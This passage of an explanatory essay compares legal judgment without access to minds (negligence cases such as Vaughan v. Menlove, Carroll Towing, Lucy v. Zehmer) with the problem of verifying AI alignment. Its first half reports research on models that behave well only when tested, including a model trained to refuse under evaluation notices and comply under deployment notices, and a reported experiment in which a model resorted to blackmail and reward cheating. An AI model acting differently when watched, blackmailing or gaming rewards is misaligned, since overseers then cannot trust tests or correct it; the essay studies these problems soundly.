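# Judging Conduct Without Access to Minds: Law, Licensing, Corporations and AI Systems

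## The claim that AI systems cannot be judged from outside, and the reply from precedent

Courts, licensing boards and regulators routinely judge people and companies without seeing into anyone's mind. Juries decide whether a driver took reasonable care, and medical boards decide whether a doctor is fit to practise, based on what people did, what they wrote down and what witnesses saw. Most societies accept these decisions, while allowing appeals. Researchers and lawyers now disagree about whether outsiders can judge artificial intelligence (AI) systems in the same way.

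Testers can watch an AI system in as many trials as they can pay for, but they want to know how it will act afterwards, with real money or real patients and nobody watching. During testing, a system that behaves well only when observed looks exactly like one that always behaves well. Some authors conclude that no outsider can ever tell the two apart. Others answer that employers cope with the same difficulty whenever they hire someone.

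*Alignment* here means that an AI system reliably acts on the aims or norms it should follow. It must do so even when nobody is checking, and most of the difficulty comes from this requirement.

### Three verdicts on a cashier

Suppose a shop's camera shows a cashier taking a twenty-dollar note from the till and pocketing it. The manager might want to reach any of three conclusions, each of which needs different evidence.

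A *verdict on an act* is a judgment that one piece of conduct met or broke a standard. If a shop forbids staff to take cash from the till and a recording shows an employee doing so, we can judge that he broke the rule without knowing what he was thinking.

A *verdict on a disposition* is a judgment about how an agent tends to act, including in situations nobody has yet observed. The manager needs one before leaving him alone with the safe next month. A single recording is weak evidence for it, because he may have taken one note in a bad week or may take one on every shift when the camera is off. Thirty days of clean recordings would be less helpful than they seem, since he knows where the camera is.

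A *verdict of blame* is a judgment that the agent is at fault and deserves a response such as censure or punishment. The agent's reasons matter to this verdict. If an employee took his bus fare from the till because the owner had told him to, he still broke the written rule, but few people would think he deserved to be fired.

To call an AI system aligned is to make a claim about its disposition. A developer who reports that a model refused 990 of 1,000 harmful requests has judged a thousand separate acts, and calling the model aligned requires a further inference from those acts to its disposition. Calling a system misaligned doesn't imply that it deserves blame, just as calling a dog dangerous doesn't imply that the dog does.

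### Four arguments for impossibility

The *impossibility claim* is that no outside observer can establish whether an AI system is aligned. Some defend it by arguing that behaviour is never enough to establish the disposition behind it. Computer scientists point out that checking a complex program against a general requirement is extremely hard and sometimes impossible in principle. Others object that "aligned" has no settled meaning, so there is nothing definite to check. Some philosophers hold that a moral judgment has to assess an agent's reasons, which outputs do not reveal.

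Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, a January 2025 opinion piece by the philosopher Marcus Arvan, states the argument from behaviour most bluntly. Arvan compares a model that has learned to tell people the truth with one that has learned to tell the truth until the first minute of 2026 and to lie afterwards if it has gained power by then. Every observation before that minute fits both models. That date has passed, but the argument holds for any later one. Arvan argues that because a model can meet endlessly many situations, endlessly many misaligned rules always fit whatever testers have seen.

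Nelson Goodman used this argument in the 1950s to show that every emerald ever examined fits both "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are green if examined before some future date and otherwise blue". People went on believing that emeralds are green. The argument works equally well against emeralds, cashiers and language models, so it cannot by itself show that language models are a special case. That would take some reason to treat the odd rule seriously in their case, and more recent work tries to supply one.

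### The non-identifiability theorem

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) restates the argument as a question of statistical identifiability, which is whether a given kind of data could ever distinguish one hypothesis from its rivals. The construction has four parts.

The *test regime*, E, is any finite testing procedure. It covers only some of the exchanges a system could have with the world. Adding tests covers more of them, but never all.

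Each *hypothesis* θ is a complete account of how the system behaves, both in exchanges that testers reach and in those they don't. "Follows the safety rule everywhere" is one θ, and "follows it in tests and otherwise saves time" is another.

Each hypothesis implies a *policy*, π(a | h, z), which gives the probability of action a after history h when the system also detects a signal z. A policy is *evaluation-aware* if it depends on a signal that correlates with the test regime, so the system can behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. This does not require self-consciousness, because the signal can be as simple as a formatting quirk that appears mostly in test questions.

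Last comes the *indistinguishability set*, which contains every hypothesis that assigns the same probability to every possible test record.

The theorem then assumes that testing is finite, that policies can depend on the signal, and that at least two hypotheses prescribe the same behaviour throughout the tests and different behaviour somewhere else. It concludes that no test of behaviour under that regime can tell those two apart. The proof takes a few lines. The probability of a given test record is a product, over the turns of the exchange, of the chance that the tester supplies that input and the chance that the system gives that response, averaged over the signals present during testing:

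P(record) = average over z of [ product over turns of P(input) × π(response | history, z) ]

The two hypotheses differ only in π, and within the tests π is the same under both. So the records have the same probabilities under both hypotheses, and so does any score or summary computed from them. A judge who has only the records can do no better than guess which hypothesis is true.

The proof is short because the third assumption already contains most of the conclusion. This isn't a defect. The theorem is useful mainly because it lets anyone who rejects the conclusion see which assumption to dispute.

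In an invented example, two programs, Steady and Switch, approve payments for a firm that requires two signatures on any payment over $10,000. Testers run thousands of made-up invoices through both programs, and for convenience they give every made-up supplier a number beginning with 99. Steady applies the rule to all invoices, while Switch applies it only when the supplier number begins with 99.

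| Invoice | Steady | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| Test, supplier 99-104, $800, one signature | pays | pays |
| Test, supplier 99-371, $12,000, one signature | refuses | refuses |
| Real, supplier 41-220, $12,000, one signature | refuses | pays |

Testing Switch on ten thousand more invoices from 99-numbered suppliers would add nothing, because those invoices would still be recognisable as tests. A single invoice with an ordinary supplier number would expose Switch at once.

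Santos-Grueiro gives a simulated version. An agent crosses a ten-by-ten grid with fatal lava tiles, and in all 1,000 test layouts blue guardrails flank the bridge. A careful agent avoids lava everywhere. A conditional agent takes the safe path where it detects plenty of guardrails and a risky shortcut where it does not. In 100,000 simulated runs under test conditions, the careful agent failed nine times (0.009 percent) and the conditional agent eight times (0.008 percent). In simulated deployment, only half the layouts had guardrails. The careful agent then failed in 0.024 percent of runs and the conditional agent in 48.381 percent, which is nearly every run without guardrails.

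The same paper derives a limit on how far a system's behaviour in tests can differ from its behaviour in use. Let V be the largest gap between the probability of some action in tests and its probability in use, and let I be the amount of information the signal carries about which of the two is going on. Then V is at most √(2I). If I is zero, V is zero and the system must act alike in both. If I is 0.005 (in natural units), V can be at most 0.1. If the signal gives the test away completely, I is about 0.69 and the formula no longer limits V. Disguising tests therefore helps, though a gap of 0.1 could still mean a lot of bad payments. Some situations are also hard to disguise. Arvan observes that no safety test has put a language model in real control of critical infrastructure, so real control, if it came, would differ from every test.

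### A small model built to switch

To show that the third assumption describes something real, Santos-Grueiro built a switching model, named the Chameleon, from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small, openly available language model. Each training prompt appeared with two opening instructions, one announcing an evaluation and the other announcing deployment. Santos-Grueiro trained the model to print the label REFUSE after the evaluation notice and COMPLY after the deployment notice. Training took only about 1,500 examples and a single pass through the data on one graphics processor. On prompts held back from training, the model printed the right label every time under both notices. A tester who used only the evaluation notice would have seen a model that always refused.

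The next experiment, in which Santos-Grueiro reworded the notices while keeping their meaning, is harder to interpret. Over 2,880 cases, the model now gave the intended label in only 15.9 percent and printed no valid label in two thirds. It printed REFUSE 458 times after reworded evaluation notices and 501 times after reworded deployment notices, and COMPLY only once. Santos-Grueiro treats the drop as a measure of how much a standard test overstates what testers know about the underlying policy. A simpler reading is that the switch depended on the exact wording of the notices and barely worked without it. On either reading, the Chameleon proves that such a model can exist, which is all the theorem requires, but it is poor evidence about a capable system that recognises tests from subtle signs.

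Santos-Grueiro calls the theorem a conditional result and denies that it makes testing useless or that good behaviour implies deception. If the systems could follow only very simple policies, with no memory and no way to represent context, testers might be able to identify the right hypothesis.

One objection is that "follow the rule" is a simpler policy than "follow the rule when the supplier number begins with 99", so if training favours simple policies, the aligned hypothesis is more likely. People believe that emeralds are green rather than grue for roughly the same reason. Santos-Grueiro replies that the Chameleon needed only a small data set and ordinary training. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because those training examples explicitly specified a switch, and the objector doubts that training would produce one otherwise.

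Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026), in *Norms at a Price*, offer a better answer. In reinforcement learning, a system adjusts its behaviour according to scores. Because only noticed behaviour is scored, the system learns a norm such as "do not do X" as a lower score for doing X when noticed. A policy of always complying and a policy of complying only when someone might be looking therefore fit all the training data equally well. An experiment to tell them apart would have to score unobserved behaviour, which Baum and colleagues call a contradiction in terms. Developers who repeatedly look for failures and train against the ones they find will keep whatever escapes detection. A follow-up co-written by Baum, *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026), adds that a norm learned as a penalty can be outweighed by a high enough reward even if detection is perfect. For norms that no gain should override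 and whose breaches people can specify in advance, it proposes making the forbidden option unavailable. The argument is a reason to take the odd rule seriously, but only measurement can show how often training produces conditional compliance.

The theorem covers only outputs. If two hypotheses imply different computations inside the model, a record of those computations could distinguish them even where the outputs match. In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (2026) also holds that approved outputs do not establish a lasting disposition, and describes experiments in which researchers altered representations of emotion concepts inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 and thereby changed how often it resorted to blackmail or cheated on its reward. A manager cannot alter a cashier's mental states in this way. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that current tools are enough for a guarantee, and Arvan thinks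 they never will be, because internal evidence also comes from a tiny sample of situations.

### Proof, and why it is out of reach in general

Tests only sample behaviour, but some programs can be proved correct. For example, a computer scientist can prove that a sorting routine puts every possible list in order without trying them all. In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) asks whether alignment could ever have a proof like that.

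Agarwal sets three requirements for a checking procedure. A procedure is *sound* if it never certifies a misaligned system, *complete* if it never rejects an aligned one, and *tractable* if its running time grows only moderately with the size of the system. A procedure can satisfy any two of these requirements, but none can satisfy all three if alignment means correct behaviour over an open-ended range of inputs.

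Part of the reason is computational. For standard feedforward neural networks, checking such a property is NP-hard, so every known method becomes impractically slow in the worst cases. For systems that can carry out any computation, the question is undecidable, which means that no program can answer it correctly in every case, however long it runs. This follows from Rice's theorem (1953), which covers all non-trivial properties of what programs compute. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) illustrate the idea in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. If someone had a perfect alignment checker, a programmer could write a system that contains the checker, runs it on the system's own code, and does the opposite of whatever the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about that system, so it could not have been perfect.

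Undecidability matters less here than it might seem. Agarwal notes that deployed language models have limited context windows and finite precision, so they do not meet the theorem's conditions, and the NP-hardness result is the relevant one for them. Melo and colleagues stress that the undecidability result concerns arbitrary systems. No general method can check every possible system, but engineers can still build particular systems from parts with proven properties. They can also place a filter after a model to replace any output that breaks a rule with an approved default answer. The combined system obeys the rule by construction, provided that the model always finishes its computation and that somebody can write the rule as a program, which is the harder condition to meet.

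Agarwal's other barrier concerns evidence. A procedure with limited time can put only finitely many questions to a system, and some misaligned system will give the same answers as an aligned one. The paper illustrates this with systems that output 1 for every number above a threshold between 0 and 1, where a threshold of 0.05 or less counts as aligned. A system with threshold 0.04 is aligned and one with 0.06 is not, yet they answer alike unless someone asks about a number between the two. A tester who knows that the boundary is 0.05 can separate these two systems by asking about 0.05, so the difficulty in this example comes from not knowing where to look. Nobody knows where to look for misalignment in real models, which makes the barrier serious in practice, but learning more about them can lower it.

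Partial guarantees are available in the meantime. Agarwal trained a tiny network to keep its output above 0.5 throughout a square region, then ran a sound checker on nested boxes inside it. The checker certified boxes covering up to 49 percent of the region and returned no answer for boxes covering 64 percent or more. Another option is to accept a small, stated chance of certifying a bad system. According to Agarwal, all current alignment testing works this way, but nobody can calculate the chance of error because nobody has an independent measure of true alignment.

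In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, published in November, Großmann (2026) collects these and similar results and states that they are worst-case results. They rule out a general procedure for certifying alignment across open-ended conditions, but a restricted system or a narrow requirement may still be easy to check. Großmann still defends the worst-case view, because a guarantee has to hold in rare and difficult cases and because rare failures add up. A system that handles fifty million requests a day and fails once in a million will fail about fifty times a day.

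### Aligned to what, and for what reasons

Großmann's critique starts, before any of this mathematics, with the target an AI system should aim at. People disagree about what it should be, and even where they agree, their intentions are hard to observe. The target also changes over time, partly because living with AI systems changes what people want. A bad outcome also doesn't prove that a system was misaligned. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. Judged by the intentions and knowledge of the time, it would have done nothing wrong, even if transformers caused great harm decades later. Großmann recommends setting the target in advance, and points to negligence law, which judges conduct by what people could have known when they acted.

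Großmann discusses a counterproposal to align systems with principles that emerge from a fair process instead of with any single set of values. He finds this more plausible but observes that people must then agree on what makes a process fair. The critique is strongest against sweeping claims such as "aligned with human values" and much weaker against a narrow rule like the two-signature rule above. Großmann accepts that people can specify targets for narrow tasks. He adds that a sound verdict on one system would not carry over to a group, since individually well-behaved systems can produce bad results together.

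The remaining issue is a model's reasons. In *Nature* in 2026, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues wrote that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it, which they call the facsimile problem. UAB, one co-author's university, reported that the group wants tests to show how and why a model responds as it does to a moral problem, because plausible advice proves little.

Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, tried to measure the gap. They asked several language models and three human annotators per case for verdicts on 500 short moral cases. For three of the five types of case, they also compared the reasons that people and models chose from a fixed list, which included harm, broken promises and disrespect. The best models matched the majority human verdict on 88 to 89 percent of cases, but their reasons matched less well. On everyday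 moral cases, the overlap between a person's reasons and a model's averaged 0.35, where 1 means identical lists.

But two human annotators who agreed on the verdicts in the same cases overlapped by only 0.42 on the grounds, and the models' overlap was only somewhat lower. Machidon and colleagues also warn that a model's stated reasons are not evidence of what produced its answer. So the study does show that matching verdicts can hide different grounds. A judge seems to need the grounds to assign blame, but often doesn't need them to judge an act.

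### The precedent argument

The *precedent argument* is the reply that institutions judge people and companies without access to their minds, so they can judge AI systems too. Arvan argues that testing can never establish alignment, yet he comes close to this view. He concludes that we can get adequate behaviour from AI systems only as societies get it from people, through policing and social practices that reward good conduct and deter bad conduct.

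Kuipers (2012) offers an early, related argument about companies in *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures*. He describes corporations as artificial agents that already live among humans, and asks how to make sure they behave as responsible members of society. American courts often judge individuals by what a reasonable person would have done in similar circumstances. In *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, Rane (2024) proposes that standard as a guide to the behaviour that developers should build into models and test for. The standard offers a way to judge a model's acts, but inferring a good disposition from good acts requires a separate argument.

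*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out that some legal concepts fit AI systems awkwardly, since negligence refers to a reasonable *person* and most crimes to a guilty *mind*. It describes two ways round the problem. Lawyers could adapt the concepts, for instance by working out what a "reasonable robot" would do, or developers could design AI agents (systems that pursue a task through a series of actions with little human direction) to avoid whatever would be a legal wrong if a human did it. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) compares how people assign blame when a human, a company or an AI system is placed in the same scenario, and cautions that people's willingness to blame a machine would not show that it can properly be blamed.

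Spelled out, the precedent argument runs as follows.

1. Courts, licensing boards and regulators reach verdicts on people and companies without access to any mind.
2. They can do so because outward evidence (conduct, records, testimony, examinations) is enough, even where the verdict concerns what someone knew or intended.
3. Their verdicts are right often enough, and they catch enough of their own mistakes, to justify relying on them.
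4. Some of these verdicts concern dispositions and hold up for conduct that nobody had yet seen.
5. When a verdict proves wrong or the conduct does harm, some person or organisation has to explain it, repair the damage and bear a sanction.
6. Whatever makes premises 2 to 5 true of people and companies is also true of AI systems, or has a workable substitute.
7. Therefore outside observers can reach verdicts on AI systems, including the verdict that a system is aligned, that are reliable enough to act on.

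If "establish" means proof of the kind Agarwal discusses, the conclusion and the impossibility claim can both be true, since no court has ever established anything about a defendant by that standard. They conflict only if the impossibility claim means that outsiders cannot reach even the modest level of confidence on which courts and boards act. The argument then depends mainly on premise 6, which Baum and colleagues give a specific reason to doubt because AI systems were shaped by a process that rewards them for passing inspection. The other premises are claims about how existing institutions perform, and each could fail separately. For example, a licensing board might be good at certifying skill but bad at predicting honesty, which would weaken premise 4 without affecting the first two.

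## The reasonable person: negligence judged by conduct

Most lawsuits over accidents are about negligence, which means taking less care than a reasonable person would have taken in the same circumstances. Negligence is a *conduct standard* (lawyers say "objective standard"), a legal test that people meet or fail by their outward behaviour, whatever they thought or intended. It gives the precedent argument its most direct support, because a court can apply it without finding out what the defendant was thinking. In 1837 an English landholder whose hay fire had burnt down a neighbour's cottages asked the judges to consider his state of mind anyway.

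### The hayrick

In the summer of 1835 a Shropshire man named Menlove stacked hay near the edge of his land, close to two cottages that his neighbour Vaughan let to tenants. Damp hay ferments and can grow hot enough to catch fire, and the state of this rick led people to argue about the danger. According to the law report of *Vaughan v. Menlove*, Menlove heard repeated warnings over five weeks. When someone advised him to take the rick down, he answered that "he would chance it". He had insured his stock. He cut a sort of chimney through the hay as a precaution, which may have made things worse, and the rick burst into flames. The fire spread to his barn and stables and then destroyed the cottages, and Vaughan claimed £500.

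At the trial Mr Justice Patteson told the jury that Menlove had to use the reasonable caution of a prudent man, and the jury found for Vaughan. Menlove's lawyer, R. V. Richards, asked for a new trial. He argued that the jury should have considered only whether Menlove had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment, and that if he had, he should not have to pay for "the misfortune of not possessing the highest order of intelligence".

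Richards defended the plea by arguing that prudence varies with people's faculties, so nobody could state what "ordinary" prudence required. Recent authority also supported him. In disputes over bills of exchange (written orders to pay, which merchants passed from hand to hand), judges had for a while asked whether the buyer of a doubtful bill took the care of a prudent man, but they had lately gone back to asking whether he was honest. Patteson, the judge who gave the prudent-man test to Menlove's jury, had himself complained that he could never understand it in the bill cases.

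All four appeal judges refused a new trial. Chief Justice Tindal answered the complaint about vagueness by saying that individual judgment would be a vaguer standard. It is "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual", so a rule based on it would be no rule at all. Juries had long been able to apply the prudent-man test to people who borrowed or looked after other people's goods. Mr Justice Park thought that, because Menlove had been warned for five weeks, the only reason to alter the verdict would be to raise the damages. Mr Justice Vaughan, who shared the claimant's surname, took the remark about chancing it as a sign that Menlove was thinking of his insurance.

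The judges never decided whether Menlove had honestly done his best, because their rule made that irrelevant. What he knew still mattered as evidence. Five weeks of warnings that his hay might catch fire proved that he could have discovered the danger, and moving the hay after those warnings did not require much intelligence. He might well have lost even under his own test of honest best effort, without the rule for which lawyers remember the case.

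### Holmes and the clumsy neighbour

The best-known defence of the rule is in *The Common Law* by Oliver Wendell Holmes (1881), who later sat on the United States Supreme Court. Holmes imagined a defendant who testifies that he thought carefully about what a prudent man would do and then did it. Even if the jurors believed him, Holmes wrote, the judge would tell them to decide whether they themselves thought the conduct prudent.

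Holmes gave two reasons for holding everyone to the same standard of conduct. The first is that nobody can precisely measure a person's powers and limitations. The second, which he found more satisfactory, is that people who live close together need one another to reach a certain average of conduct. A man born hasty and awkward may be forgiven "in the courts of Heaven", but his accidents hurt his neighbours as much as carelessness would.

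If courts ignored the defendant's mind only because they could not see into it, a reliable mind-reading device would change the law of negligence. On Holmes's preferred reason, the device would change very little, because the defendant's neighbours would still want their homes protected from damage. Courts have arranged negligence law so that they seldom need to know what the defendant was thinking.

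Holmes accepted that a man may have as bad a heart as he likes so long as his conduct stays within the rules, but alignment requires much more. In a negligence case the court judges an act, so a driver who took proper care because a police car was behind him has met the standard as fully as anyone.

Holmes also expected precise rules about particular precautions to replace "the care of a prudent man" as experience built up. His oldest example is a law of King Alfred's about a man impaled on a spear that someone else is carrying. The carrier was liable if the point was three fingers higher than the butt, but not if he held the spear level.

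### How a negligence verdict is built

A claimant has to show that four things are each more likely than not. The defendant owed a *duty* of care, which people generally owe to anyone their conduct puts at physical risk. The defendant *breached* that duty by taking less than reasonable care. The claimant suffered *harm*, and the breach *caused* it. Menlove would have been just as careless if his rick had smouldered and gone out, but nobody could have sued him. Courts therefore see only the careless acts that happen to do damage, which are a small and unrepresentative share.

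Breach is the hard part of negligence, and the American judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, reduced it to three quantities. In January 1944, soon after a tug's crew had adjusted the mooring lines, six barges broke away from a Manhattan pier. One of them, the *Anna C*, hit a tanker, and the tanker's propeller broke a hole near the barge's bottom. Tugs with pumps came to help and could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking, and it sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had been ashore for twenty-one hours and later made up a story to explain his absence.

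To decide whether the owner was careless in leaving the barge unattended, Hand wrote P for the probability that she would break away, L for the injury if she did, and B for the burden of adequate precautions. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

Hand gave no figures for these quantities, so these are invented. Suppose an attendant costs $20 a day and a sinking costs $50,000. On a quiet day, the chance that an attendant would prevent a sinking is 1 in 10,000. P × L is then $5, and the owner may reasonably leave the barge unattended. In a crowded wartime harbour the chance is 1 in 500, so P × L is $100 and the owner should have paid for the attendant. P × L equals the cost of the attendant when the chance is 1 in 2,500.

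Hand's ruling was narrower than his formula. He held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours in daylight, and remarked that the barge must not become the attendant's prison. The owner's share of the loss depended on what an attendant would have prevented. The owner could recover the full cost of the collision because an attendant would not have stopped the barges from breaking loose, but had to bear a third of the cost of the sinking because an attendant would have noticed the leak and called for help.

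Judges rarely have numbers like these. Open Casebook's *The Modern Negligence Standard*, a collection of cases and notes for law students, says that judges seldom invoke the cost-benefit test, although many people believe it influences them tacitly. The formula still helps show what makes an act careless: a likely or serious danger that could have been avoided with little money or effort.

### Foresight and hindsight

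P and L are estimates made before the accident, so leaving the *Anna C* empty would be reasonable on the quiet day and careless on the crowded day, whether or not she sank. The Minnesota Supreme Court wrote in *Dellwo v. Pearson* (1961) that "negligence is tested by foresight but proximate cause is determined by hindsight". A twelve-year-old boy had driven a motorboat across the fishing line of a couple trolling on a lake. His propeller wound in the line, the reel broke apart, and a piece of it went through the woman's glasses and injured her eye. The court held that the boy was careless only if he should have anticipated some injury to others. If he was careless, he was liable for the injury that followed, even though nobody would have predicted it.

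Other courts ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm. Rane recounts a 1949 case in which a company had a young man clean coin-operated machines with gasoline in a room with a lit heater. A rat with gasoline on its fur ran out of a machine, caught fire at the heater and ran back inside, and the machine exploded. The company lost because it could have foreseen an explosion, even though it could not have foreseen the rat.

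Jurors know the outcome of the conduct they are judging, and people tend to think a decision less reasonable when it has turned out badly. A judge can tell jurors to disregard the outcome but cannot check whether they have.

### Who gets an allowance

Courts do not hold everyone to the same standard. Open Casebook collects the exceptions, many of them from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's influential summary of American law.

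| Defendant | Standard |
|---|---|
| Child under five | Cannot be negligent |
| Older child | A careful child of the same age, intelligence and experience |
| Child doing something dangerous that adults usually do, such as driving | Adult standard |
| Person with a physical disability | A careful person with the same disability |
| Person who suddenly loses consciousness | Negligent only if the attack was foreseeable |
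| Adult with a mental illness or low ability | Ordinary standard |
| Beginner | Ordinary standard, except towards someone who knew, such as an instructor |

When courts allow for a disability, they can require more care as well as less. In a Pennsylvania case from 1942, a nearly blind salesman walking without a cane fell into a trench in the pavement. The court held that he was careless because a prudent blind man would have used a cane, a dog or a companion. Ten years later, another blind man, who was using a cane, fell into an open cellar and kept his damages. Jacobus tenBroek, a blind scholar at Berkeley, complained in 1966 that sighted judges were imposing their own idea of how a blind man should get about.

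Holmes explained the allowances as covering defects that everyone can recognise. This accounts for the allowances for blindness and small children, and for why the boy in the motorboat got none. People on the water can't tell whether a child or an adult is steering an approaching boat, so they can't take extra care. But courts also excuse drivers who have heart attacks at the wheel, even though other drivers get no warning. Ease of proof probably explains part of the pattern, since a doctor can confirm a heart attack, but a court would have to measure stupidity to make allowances for it.

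Judges have struggled most with mental illness. In *Breunig v. American Family Insurance* (1970), Erma Veith had driven into a truck, believing that God was steering her car and that she could fly like Batman. The Wisconsin Supreme Court said that a sudden delusion without warning should excuse a driver, as a heart attack would. But it upheld the verdict against her insurer because she had been having religious visions for some time, and the jury could infer that she had reason to expect trouble while driving, although two jurors saw no evidence of this. Her liability depended on what she knew about her own mind, which the jury had to infer from what she had said and done.

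### Hart's objection

In the 1960s, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained what is troubling about the rows of that table that give no allowance. He separated two questions about negligence. Did the defendant fail to take precautions that a reasonable person with normal capacities would have taken? Could this defendant, with the capacities he actually had, have taken them? A court that asks only the first question may condemn someone who could not have done better. Hart thought that people could deserve punishment for negligence, but only if the answer to both questions was yes.

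Defenders of the ordinary rule reply that a negligence verdict normally orders compensation, not punishment. Even if neither party could have helped what happened, one of them must bear the loss, and it seems fairer that it be the one who caused the harm than the one who suffered it. The court in *Breunig* listed this among the traditional reasons for making mentally ill people pay, along with encouraging relatives to look after them and discouraging false claims of insanity. Tony Honoré, another Oxford lawyer, later defended the practice as a kind of fair bet, in which people keep the benefits when their conduct turns out well and so should pay when it turns out badly. The bet is unfair to someone bound to lose it, and Honoré exempted people who lack a minimum capacity for reasoned choice.

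These replies justify compensation but not blame. If Menlove really was too dull to understand the danger, it was fair to make him pay for the cottages but would have been unfair to despise him. A court also cannot answer Hart's second question from the conduct alone, because it needs to know what the person was capable of. Negligence law can do without access to minds partly because so little of it depends on blame.

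### What people mean by "reasonable"

Jurors get little explanation of the word "reasonable", which could mean what people usually do or what they ought to do. Tobia (2018) tested which meaning ordinary people use. Some participants estimated the average amount of something, others the ideal amount, and others the reasonable amount. The questions covered legal matters such as lawyers' fees, loan interest and the time allowed for accepting a contract offer. The reasonable figure tended to fall between the other two. Tobia concludes that reasonableness is partly statistical and partly prescriptive.

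Judges also do not assume that usual conduct is reasonable. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held two tugs responsible for barges lost in a gale off New Jersey because the tugs had no radio receivers to pick up weather warnings, even though few coastal tugs had receivers at the time.

Hand's formula has less support among the public. In Jaeger (2021), lay people leaned towards judging reasonableness by what people do rather than by an economic weighing of costs and benefits. In *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, Tobia (2026) reviews the experiments so far and finds that they count against both intuitive cost-benefit analysis and a demanding moral criterion, and favour a standard somewhere in between. Courts in many countries use similar terms, so Tobia (2025) looks for a conceptual core of the idea beyond American law.

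None of this shows that juries get the right answer, and it is hard to see what could, because there is no independent record of which defendants were careless. Agarwal likewise found no independent measure of true alignment. We can see that courts disagree. New York holds a child who plays golf to an adult's standard but North Dakota does not, and courts in Illinois and Arizona differ about bicycles. Rane is more optimistic, and argues that because few disputes reach court, people must largely agree on what is reasonable. That is weak evidence, since people also stay out of court because lawyers are expensive. A better argument for the system is that it tolerates mistakes, since a wrong verdict costs somebody money and the losing side can appeal.

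In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) proposes using language models to simulate lay judgments of reasonableness. The simulations would be much cheaper than surveys, and judges could check their own intuitions against them. But in a lawsuit about a language model's conduct, one model's output would help set the standard for another's conduct, and the court would need real people's answers to check that the two models did not make the same errors.

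### A farm sold as a joke

Contract law uses the same outward test to decide what a person agreed to. In December 1952, W. O. Lucy and A. H. Zehmer were drinking in Zehmer's restaurant in Virginia when Lucy offered $50,000 for Zehmer's farm. Zehmer wrote out an agreement to sell on the back of a restaurant bill, then rewrote it so that his wife could sign too, and she did. When Lucy tried to complete the purchase, Zehmer said he had been bluffing and it was all a joke between two drunks.

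In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), Virginia's highest court made Zehmer honour an offer to sell that he said was a joke, because Lucy could reasonably believe it was serious. As Rane reports, the judges looked to the outward expression of Zehmer's intention "rather than to his secret and unexpressed intention". The test also protects speakers, since there would have been no contract if Lucy had known that Zehmer was joking. Rane's example of an unreasonable listener is a teenager who unsuccessfully sued Pepsi for a Harrier fighter jet that a commercial appeared to offer in exchange for reward points.

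The test also applies easily to machines that produce text. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held an airline liable for false information that its chatbot had given a customer. The tribunal did not need to ask what the chatbot meant, because the customer had reasonably relied on what it wrote and the airline had put the chatbot on its website.

### A standard for models, or for the people who use them

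Rane proposes treating reasonable behaviour as a separate goal from intelligence. Researchers usually count a model's errors, whereas a court would also ask whether a careful person could have made them, and whether the people nearby could have understood them, worked around them and limited the damage. A model that makes few errors might still do badly by this standard if those errors are bizarre. Rane accepts that the goal would be wrong for some systems, such as those that play Go or predict protein structures, which are valuable because they find solutions people would not. Ideas of reasonable conduct also vary from place to place. For example, a system built in the United States to spot poachers in African parks might flag farmers who are protecting their livestock.

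For harm, Rane relies on foreseeability. Developers could argue that nobody predicted a particular failure, as the cleaning company could have argued that nobody predicted the rat. Rane answers that everyone knows models behave erratically, so erratic behaviour is itself a foreseeable risk. But this reasoning makes nearly all failures foreseeable. Unless the court also asks which precautions were worth taking, the developer is liable for nearly all of them, and negligence becomes strict liability, under which a defendant pays for the harm however careful it was.

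In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that a company might escape liability by handing a job to an AI program, because many legal rules, including those for some crimes, depend on what the actor intended. Present AI programs do not have intentions in the way that humans do. Ayres and Balkin propose two remedies that the law already uses. A court can presume that a program intends the foreseeable consequences of what it does, or it can ignore intention and apply a standard of reasonable behaviour.

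The law sometimes judges people by a gentler, subjective test. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court required prosecutors in cases about threats to prove that the speaker had some awareness of how threatening the words were, because otherwise people would censor themselves for fear of prosecution. That reasoning doesn't apply to a program, which has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear. Hart's objection is also much weaker here, because finding a program's output unreasonable does not condemn a person who was doing his best.

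The duties then fall on people. Ayres and Balkin compare AI programs to employees or other agents who act for a principal. They argue that whoever uses a program should answer for what it does on their behalf, for training or supervising it badly, and for offering it to others when it creates foreseeable risks. Replacing a human agent with an artificial one should not lower the duty of care. If someone asks a chatbot for a list of a neighbour's crimes and it invents some, Ayres and Balkin would treat the chatbot as a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, because it does not research a subject before it produces text. Its designers should have chosen training material carefully, filtered the output, tested the product and kept it up to date. A user who publishes the list without checking it can be liable too.

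This settles who pays by having the court judge whether a company took reasonable care, instead of judging the AI system itself. The verdict therefore may not reflect whether the system is aligned. A hospital might take every sensible precaution with a misaligned system and owe nothing when it fails, or be careless with an aligned system and lose the case.

### Who is the reasonable machine?

To judge the system's own act, a court would need someone to compare it with. Imagine software that checks prescriptions for a chain of pharmacies. It has data on every published drug interaction, and no pharmacist knows them all. About once in 50,000 prescriptions, for reasons nobody understands, it reads a dose of 1.0 milligrams as 10.

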